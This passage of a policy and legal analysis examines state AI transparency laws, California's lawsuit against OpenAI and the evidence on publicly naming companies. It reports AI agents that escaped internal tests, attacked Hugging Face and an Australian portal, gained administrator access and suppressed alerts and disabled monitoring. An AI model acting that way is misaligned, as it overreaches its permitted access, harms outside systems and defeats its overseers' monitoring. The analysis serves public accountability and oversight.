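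| Output under the state laws | Does it name the developer? | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Yes, because the developer publishes them | What the developer promises and says it has done |
| The state's annual summary of incidents | No | How many incidents there were, and of what kinds |
| New York's list of registered developers | Yes | That the developer has registered |
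| Illinois audit summary | Yes, because the developer publishes it | What an outside auditor concluded about the developer's compliance |
| A lawsuit by an attorney general | Yes | What the state alleges, before a court has ruled |

The audit summary is the only one of these outputs that could regularly give the public an outsider's judgement of a named developer's practices. One weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other. Another is that a summary can leave out embarrassing details. The Illinois attorney general can ask for the full report, which should discourage a developer from publishing a misleading summary.

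State incident summaries will be less informative. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Illinois will publish its first summary in 2029 and must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The state's reports could therefore take a year to mention an incident from early 2028, and even then readers wouldn't learn whose model was involved.

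The laws also differ in how easily incident reports reach someone who can sue. In Illinois, developers send the reports to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. In New York, reports go to the new office, which must consider passing them to the attorney general but doesn't have to do so. California's Office of Emergency Services can also choose whether to pass reports on. An attorney general who never sees a report can't sue over what it contains, so these rules affect how often the public will see a developer's name.

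New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited people with inside knowledge of AI companies to send her confidential complaints, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal briefings. She pointed to existing laws on data security and hacking, which she can use before the RAISE Act takes effect.

### Why did legislators choose anonymity?

California's constitution requires the legislature to make findings when a law limits access to official records. For SB 53, the legislature said that the reports the law keeps secret might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

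An incident report might describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed or a method that criminals could copy, which is a good reason to keep technical details secret. The case for withholding the developer's name is weaker, because the name would help a criminal very little. The danger should also diminish once the developer has fixed the problem, but SB 53 sets no date after which the public can request a report. The legislature could have delayed disclosure instead of preventing it indefinitely.

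A stronger argument for anonymity, which the legislature didn't include in its finding, is that developers will report more if their reports don't attract publicity. This matters particularly when the definition of an incident is open to interpretation, because a company that fears publicity can persuade itself that the law doesn't apply. A $1 million penalty won't do much to change its mind, since for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's revenue. With a penalty this small, the state has good reason to make reporting as painless as possible.

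An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing. The final law instead has developers send summaries of these assessments to the state in confidence. The committee also proposed annual audits from 2030, which the final law doesn't require.

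The definition of an incident also changed. The July bill counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount and no need for an injury. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified more easily under that wording. As the legislature revised the bill, it became more secretive in some ways and more transparent in others. The anonymous annual summary was one of the committee's proposals for making it more transparent, because the previous version had no public summary of incidents.

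Lawmakers also changed who receives the reports. The July version of California's bill would have had developers report incidents to the attorney general, who also enforces the law. New York's original RAISE Act gave its attorney general access to unredacted safety plans. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version put a new office in charge to match California's law. Reporting to an agency that can't sue may encourage candour in the same way as anonymity, but it also makes it easier for serious misconduct to go unpunished.

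The same laws also contain arguments for publicity. SB 53's findings say that voluntary reporting by developers has been inconsistent, and that whistleblower protections and sharing information with the public are key ways to increase transparency. Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, spoke of "transparency, accountability and public safety". An anonymous report can help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but it can't help a hospital decide whose model to buy.

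### Japan, China and the UK

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines and no express power to publish names. Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have harmed people's rights, and to respond with guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures. Companies must cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

Press coverage of Japan's bill suggested that the government might name businesses in serious cases. The phrase "other necessary measures" may be broad enough to allow this, but the Act doesn't specify how serious a case has to be, who would decide or whether the company could reply first. Japan's approach is better described as cooperation, with publicity as a possible threat, than as a system of naming.

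China has a system for publicly naming developers, though it grew out of privacy and consumer protection rather than concern about advanced AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly publishes lists of apps that break its rules, giving each app's name, developer, version tested and the problem found. The ministry has often told companies privately to fix a problem and then named those that missed the deadline. An app that still doesn't comply can be removed from app stores.

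In May 2025 a national cybersecurity notification centre named 35 apps for collecting personal data improperly, including the AI apps Kimi, from Moonshot AI, and Qingyan, from the company now known as Z.ai. The centre said that Qingyan collected more data than its users had authorised and that Kimi collected data not directly related to what the app did.

Unlike the American laws, these lists give the public an official finding against a named product without a lawsuit. A developer can also check and correct a short entry about a specific version more easily than a general accusation of carelessness. But the findings concern how an app handles data, not whether Moonshot or Z.ai tests dangerous models safely. Chinese courts and newspapers also have less freedom to challenge an agency that names the wrong company.

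The UK has no law like the AI Act or the American state laws on developers of the most advanced models. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can investigate and name online services under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner's Office can do the same to companies that misuse personal data. Either could act against an AI developer whose product falls within its remit. Neither has a general power to inspect how a developer contains its agents during an internal test, or to penalise it for containing them badly.

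If an incident like the attack on Hugging Face began in a London laboratory, the AI Security Institute would need the company's permission to investigate.

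## What has happened to developers that governments accused?

California could investigate the attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's permission. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, becoming the first state to do so specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Most government accusations against developers are still unproven. Several concern products on sale to the public, which raise different questions from how a company tests its models.

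| Government action | What it concerns | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit against OpenAI | Development and testing | Filed in November 2026, no ruling |
| Letter from 15 states to OpenAI | Development and testing | Demand for transparency, August 2026 |
| Australia's statement about its Medicare portal | An OpenAI agent's intrusion | OpenAI accepted that its models did it |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Several developers' safety | Under investigation |
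| New York's call for whistleblowers | AI companies in general | Gathering evidence |
| Suits by at least eight states against OpenAI | ChatGPT as a released product | Filed, unproven |
| Actions over sexual images made with Grok | A released product | Temporary bans in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, formal investigations elsewhere |

### What California alleges

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page complaint that names the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group, the business, and leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company later that month, although International Business Times UK dates the subpoena to October.

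The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards for the tests. Removing safeguards is a weak basis for blame on its own, because the UK's AI Security Institute also does it to measure the worst a model can do. The allegation is stronger when combined with the claim that OpenAI's containment and monitoring didn't make up for the missing safeguards. The attack lasted about two and a half days. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In Forlini's chronology, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face first, the day after the public announcement. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

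California also alleges that OpenAI misled people. The company had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control, with constant oversight and in well-fortified sandboxes. The state says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. Some of this has support outside the complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

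To show the court a pattern, Bonta's complaint also describes intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government systems, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Associated Press reported that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If these accounts are accurate, the problem went beyond a single badly built test.

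The last group of allegations concerns OpenAI's behaviour after the attack. California accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). NPR also reported an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The statement NPR quoted did not address the allegation about employees.

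### What does "over 80" count?

California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

As people repeated the number, they described what it counted in more alarming terms. In the complaint, it counts losses of control. Bonta's statement to the press called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint then described the attack as one of at least 80 reported "cyber incidents". A loss of control during testing needn't involve an attack. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop but never leaves its sandbox might qualify under a broad definition. International Business Times UK was more careful, pointing out that the company had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

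OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. California disputes this, citing the June intrusion into an Australian health statistics portal. They may be measuring severity differently, since the Hugging Face attack was larger, involving hundreds of agents, but a breach of a government system may be more worrying.

A court could not judge OpenAI's practices from the figure without knowing what the company counted and how many tests it ran. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in a million would be 0.008%. Even the lower rate could be unacceptable if a few incidents were serious. A rival that reported only five might be safer, or it might have looked less carefully.

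### Unfair competition

The first legal claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers as well as competitors. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three.

"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in criminal law. California courts ask whether a practice is likely to deceive members of the public. When the attorney general sues, he has to identify what OpenAI told people and show that it was misleading, but he doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a particular customer believed the statement and lost money. Courts usually dismiss vague boasts, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as sales talk. But a judge can compare a specific statement, such as that staff constantly monitor tests, with the company's records.

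The public includes businesses, and a bank that connects OpenAI's agents to its computers has good reason to care whether the company can control them. OpenAI could argue that its customers didn't care how it ran internal experiments, but that argument better fits someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday and probably never read about the company's sandboxes.

To prove a practice unlawful, California has to show that it violated another law, such as one against unauthorised access to computers. That may be hard, because hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI says its models did things it did not intend. California would have an easier case if it could rely on a law that punishes carelessness.

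A practice can be "unfair" without violating another law, but this category is the least settled of the three. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. Under the first approach, OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous models is useful because it reveals what they can do before criminals find out. The state could agree but argue that testing them without adequate monitoring is not useful.

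### Public nuisance

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Governments have traditionally used this law against things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state must show that the interference affects a considerable number of people and is substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the activity's social value. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

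The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also objects to making the public bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is a good reason to use nuisance law, which fits the situation better than consumer law because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test and couldn't have protected itself by choosing another supplier.

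The best-known modern example in California is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which local governments sued former makers of lead paint. A state appeals court upheld liability because the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Under that court's reasoning, OpenAI's alleged knowledge would matter. The complaint cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, going back nearly a decade, as evidence that it understood the danger.

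Signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping from their environment are better evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen than anything it wrote years earlier. A developer can know that AI might one day be used for hacking without knowing that a particular test is likely to go wrong. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His surprise gives OpenAI some support, but he hadn't seen the earlier signs.

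Causation should be easier to prove than it was for lead paint, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. Proving large-scale harm will be harder, because lead paint was in a vast number of homes, while the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials at Hugging Face. NPR reported that the lawsuit also cites possible future attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before it does damage, but California would have to show that the threat is probable and not just imaginable.

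OpenAI can also argue that it has already removed much of the danger. It promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state will presumably answer that the problems OpenAI disclosed in October show the danger continues.

### How much could it cost?

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, test its models safely, return money or property gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint's title lists civil penalties and "other equitable relief", although NPR described the money as damages. Civil penalties are a punishment and go to public funds, so Hugging Face would not necessarily receive anything.

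The profits may be difficult to calculate because a prototype that OpenAI never sold earned nothing directly. The state could instead try to trace profits to customers who bought OpenAI's products because of its safety assurances, but it would need evidence that the assurances affected sales.

Each defendant faces a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation the state proves. The penalty for a single violation would be trivial for OpenAI, so whether the total is significant depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. The table shows the maximum if both defendants were liable for every violation. The figure of one million readers is invented.

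| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading assurance | 1 million | $5 billion |

The largest figure is 12,500 times the smallest, even though both use the same rate per violation. OpenAI might owe far more for describing its tests misleadingly than for letting its agents attack another company.

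Judges can impose less than the maximum. The statute directs them to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant can afford. If a judge chose $50 instead of $2,500 for each of the million readers, the two defendants would owe $100 million between them.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California accused the company of misleading patients and doctors about the risks of surgical mesh. The trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, based largely on individual marketing communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, for a total of about $344 million. An appeals court cut this by about $42 million, to about $302 million, because the state hadn't proved what sales representatives said in their conversations.

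The count will depend on records that OpenAI holds, such as how many people in California opened a particular safety page. Until the state has those records, any estimate is close to a guess.

### OpenAI's answer and what the case may reveal

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem its rivals share. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He didn't deny that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

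Some evidence suggests the problem is widespread. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If that is normal in the industry, OpenAI may be no more careless than its competitors.

But a common practice can still be unsafe. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. California's claims rest on different laws, but a judge could reason the same way. The argument that OpenAI was singled out is more persuasive as a criticism of Bonta's choice of defendant than as a defence of OpenAI's testing. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own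 disclosures, so other companies could conclude that openness is punished.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could give a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could matter even if California loses. METR and Redwood had to accept the period and topics that OpenAI chose, but a judge can order the company to produce relevant records it would prefer to keep private.

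Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley, warned that court cases provide this visibility only if the parties don't settle before trial. Companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing, so OpenAI could pay a large sum without the public ever finding out whether its practices were unsafe or illegal.

A court order has to be specific enough for a company to tell whether it is obeying, and "test your models safely" is too vague. The judge would need to specify precautions, such as having a person available to stop every high-risk test, even though the industry hasn't agreed on a standard. OpenAI is based in California, so an order there would reach its headquarters, and Myrow thought it could also send a signal to rivals.

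### Other accusations about testing

Other states acted before California but did not go as far. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Myrow reported that the states also told the company to preserve its records about Hugging Face. Without old alerts and staff messages, nobody could later establish what OpenAI knew before the attack.

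The coalition's language was less consistent than its demands. Bird's announcement presented OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" as an established fact. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said only that the company may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. It also quoted Sunday on the dangers of releasing powerful systems without enough safeguards. The attack came from an internal test, so safeguards on released products wouldn't have prevented it.

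The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and said it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters, September 2026, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Myrow described the inquiry as following the Hugging Face attack, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If Axios is right, the attack may have given the FTC new evidence but can't have been the original reason for the inquiry.

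Under federal law, the FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People whose data was on a hacked server couldn't have avoided the attack, but the agency would still have to prove the injury was substantial. Its inquiry is not a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic, and Myrow noted that such investigations can take years.

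New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI insiders to send confidential complaints. The invitation doesn't establish that any company did wrong, but the complaints could supply evidence that outsiders usually lack. For example, an engineer can say whether staff ignored an alert or never received it. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. If OpenAI discouraged its employees from raising safety concerns, as California alleges, a confidential channel would be especially useful there.

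The Australian government named OpenAI without first going to court. OpenAI's admission about the Medicare portal settled who was responsible for the intrusion faster than a trial could have, but it did not settle whether the company had broken Australian law.

The incident is now part of California's case, though the emphasis has shifted slightly. The complaint mentions foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", and International Business Times UK reported an allegation that the models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. The Australian government had said the agent accessed no personal information. These accounts are compatible, because unpublished statistics do not necessarily identify patients, and an intruder can enter a database without opening the sensitive records in it. But a reader of the complaint alone might assume that OpenAI's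 agents had seen Australians' medical records.

### ChatGPT as a product

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case. According to the Associated Press, those states allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt or kill themselves or others. They say it appears agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. These allegations remain unproven. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

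Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General called it the first state-led lawsuit against Altman. The complaint alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of users' safety, ignored repeated warnings from experts, and collected data from children without meaningful parental oversight. It contains ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times California's rate, but the total penalty could easily depend more on the number of violations.

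Florida also uses consumer protection and public nuisance law, but its case needs quite different evidence from California's. Florida has to connect the design of a released product to harm its users suffered. It can obtain the conversations, but it then has to show that ChatGPT's replies contributed to what a person did, which is difficult when that person was already in distress. California doesn't face that problem over Hugging Face, because the agents carried out the attack themselves. However, a great many people use ChatGPT, which may make it easier for Florida to show that the alleged danger affects the community.

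Florida also relies on strict liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Florida could therefore win on that count without proving that OpenAI's practices were careless, but it would have to prove this to win on negligence, another of the ten counts.

The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, AFP reported. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The accusation concerns how OpenAI responds to its customers' behavior, so a perfect sandbox or a more truthful account of internal testing would not address it.

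If one of these product cases succeeds, it will provide little evidence about safety practices in OpenAI's laboratory, because a company could contain its experimental agents perfectly and still sell a chatbot that harms teenagers.

### Sexual images made with Grok

The actions against Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, also concern a released product. In January 2026, several governments responded to reports that people were using Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok had posted many of the images publicly under its own name, so nobody needed server logs to trace them.

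Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines did the same a few days later. These official decisions took effect immediately, but they were precautions, not court judgments. The Philippines lifted its block after about a week. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia did so in early February on condition that the company keep its promises.

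Other authorities opened cases instead. Britain's Ofcom announced on 12 January that it would investigate whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that decision concerned matters such as the site's blue verification ticks and made no finding about Grok.

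Both cases examined X's duties as an online platform, not how xAI trained and tested its models. The same group owned both companies at the time, but a ruling on X's conduct would not necessarily show whether xAI had tested Grok carefully before releasing it, because X might have broken the law by failing to remove images quickly in either case.

In California, Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into the developer itself, xAI, on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images. Such a letter states the attorney general's view of the law and warns of a lawsuit, but only a court can impose a penalty for breaking that law.

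X announced on 14 January that it had introduced measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement did not cover sexualised images of partly clothed children or of adults.

Governments could pressure xAI within days because they could cut off its users. Blocking ChatGPT would put similar commercial pressure on OpenAI, but it wouldn't stop an experimental agent from escaping an internal test.

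## Does naming change what developers do?

Indonesia and Malaysia put pressure on xAI by cutting off users' access to Grok, but most bodies that name a developer can't do that. Their reports and ratings influence developers only if other people act on them.

After a developer is named, customers might switch to a rival or demand better safeguards before they sign a contract. Investors might pay less for its shares if they expect lawsuits or lost sales. Staff might object or leave, which would hurt the developer because few people know how to train the most advanced models. Regulators might use the published evidence to open a case. Rivals might fix their own problems for fear of being named next.

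The effect of naming is hard to measure because naming one company may frighten others into improving. If all the others improve, a comparison of named and unnamed companies will show little difference between them, which may be mistaken for evidence that naming doesn't work.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, predicted that regular government testing of AI products would push companies to improve in order to avoid bad publicity or new rules. Their main example was an audit of facial analysis software.

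### The companies in the Gender Shades audit

That audit, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is also the subject of the closest study of naming in AI. They tested whether software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

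*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first study named the companies. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study did not cover.

| Company | Named in the first study | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
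| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4% |

The named companies all improved a great deal, mostly where their products had been worst. Amazon's software still misidentified the sex of nearly one in three darker-skinned women.

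The main weakness of the comparison is that it lacks 2017 error rates for the unnamed companies. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 49% that year, Amazon improved as much as IBM without being named. If it was 31%, Amazon didn't improve at all. Raji and Buolamwini could show that the unnamed companies were behind in 2018, but not that they had improved more slowly.

The follow-up to *Gender Shades* also didn't choose its unnamed companies at random. It included Kairos because the company had responded publicly to the first study, so it plainly knew about the problem. It included Amazon because police were using its software, and the American Civil Liberties Union had published its own critical test of that software less than a month before the follow-up. Amazon was therefore "unnamed" only in that *Gender Shades* hadn't named it. With five companies, one unusual case can also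 change the comparison. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was only 5.5 percentage points lower than Kairos's.

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their improved products, which is better evidence that the audit influenced the companies.

It is less clear that public naming prompted the companies' updates. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their paper privately, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times published the names on 9 February. IBM released its new version two weeks later, which was hardly enough time to build and test one, so it probably started work after the private warning or even earlier. Microsoft and Megvii released their updates a day apart, about six months after the warning. The companies may have responded to the test results, to the prospect of publicity or to the publicity itself, and the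 study can't separate these causes.

The improvement was also limited to telling men from women, which is only one use of facial analysis. Whittlestone and Clark noted that a 2019 US government evaluation of more than a hundred facial recognition systems still found significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

In June 2020, during nationwide protests over police racism, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. The protests explain the timing much better than the audit, which campaigners and politicians had been citing in their letters for two years. The audit probably contributed by giving critics evidence they could use once the political climate changed.

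### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A study of workplace safety in the United States comes much closer to an experiment. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a large penalty. The threshold was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest.

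A researcher can't just compare publicised workplaces with all the others, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders. But a factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably very similar to one with a $39,000 penalty, and only the first was likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA hadn't announced its threshold for publicity, so managers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. The economist Matthew Johnson used this threshold in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

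An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), sets out the calculation. Workplaces in the same industry and within 5 km of one just above the threshold for a press release had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near one just below it. OSHA officials often ignored their own rule, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an actual press release, Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations. Workplaces near a site just below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a reduction of about 73%.

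Several checks support the result. Johnson found no effect at made-up thresholds, where OSHA's policy didn't change. He also found none in other industries, which a general local crackdown would probably have affected. Workplaces exposed to the publicity also had fewer deaths and serious accidents, so managers were doing more than correcting their paperwork.

The effect weakens with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a reduction of about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km.

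Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, but counted only workplaces within 5 km. He told Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*) that for the larger figure he assumed about 311 later inspections within 50 km and a 30% reduction in violations at each. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) gives 48% as the usual reduction at a workplace that OSHA has inspected. A rough check with these numbers gives 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections, close to Johnson's figure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many similar workplaces are nearby and would be much smaller for an industry with a dozen companies.

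The study provides much less evidence about the companies named in press releases. The publicised workplaces also seemed to improve, but few had a later inspection that Johnson could use, and he called this result only suggestive.

### Would it work the same way in AI?

Johnson's evidence suggests that managers were worried about how their workers would react. The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, where employees could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. It also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the agency's press releases more than its fines.

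Leading AI researchers have bargaining power of a different kind, because rivals compete to hire them. But unlike a factory worker who reads about missing guardrails, an engineer at an AI company usually isn't in any special danger from its failed tests. The engineer might still object on principle, or agree with the company that the risk is worth taking.

OSHA's policy also worked partly because it surprised companies. A manager who read about a neighbouring firm learned that the agency had started to name companies. By late 2026 every large AI developer already knew it could end up in the news, so it would learn less from one more report.

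The OSHA releases followed an inspection and an official penalty. Much of the public naming of AI developers involves unproven accusations or disputed ratings, which a company can dismiss more easily. The study is therefore good evidence that a credible public finding can change an industry, but weaker evidence that a critical report from a non-profit will.

### How surgeons improved their scores

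Publicity can also encourage people to improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The best-known example comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons performing bypass operations, adjusted for how ill their patients were, and Pennsylvania soon did the same.

Early results looked promising. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) found that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

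A surgeon whose death rate is published can lower it by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are should remove the reward for turning them away, but only if the adjustment captures everything the surgeon can see. Schneider and Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996) and found that 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients because of the reports.

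In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined whether public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania harmed patients. They compared elderly heart attack patients in those states with those elsewhere, including patients who had no surgery, so they could detect harm to people whom surgeons had turned away. The report cards led hospitals to operate on healthier patients, and outcomes got worse for sicker ones.

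AI developers can also make their improvements look larger by choosing which results to count. After *Gender Shades*, IBM announced that its new software misidentified 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a customer could also ignore the less certain answers, but it leaves out the harder cases.

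A developer that knows which tests are coming could also train a model to do well on them. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rating, for example, uses only 25 scenarios, and a developer that learned what they were could fix the model's behavior in those 25 without making it more honest elsewhere. OSHA is harder to fool because its inspectors visit the workplace and can look for hazards the manager wants to hide.

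### Ratings and accusations in 2025 and 2026

Grades in the Future of Life Institute's index show no sign that being rated improves developers' practices. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both winter 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's grade rose, and four companies' grades fell. The criteria changed between those editions, so the lower grades do not necessarily mean the companies got worse.

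The Midas Project's accusations have produced little visible change either, since its complaints about OpenAI in September were similar to those it made in February. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework between those months, but that document concerns legal requirements, so the law explains it better than the watchdog's complaints do.

Campaigners could easily claim too much credit for Google's late publication of safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published them months before British parliamentarians signed their open letter, so the letter can't have been the reason. Earlier criticism in the press may have led the company to publish sooner.

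The clearest change after public criticism came when X restricted Grok's images. The outcry probably persuaded governments to act, but the threat of losing users in whole countries gave X a stronger reason to respond than the outcry alone did.

### Why did developers pause training?

Developers made much larger changes after the summer's attacks. The table compares what happened shortly before each one.

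| Change in 2026 | What came before it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | The attack on Hugging Face and a demand from 15 states | The attack |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, August | OpenAI's admission, then Anthropic's own disclosures | Incidents at both companies |
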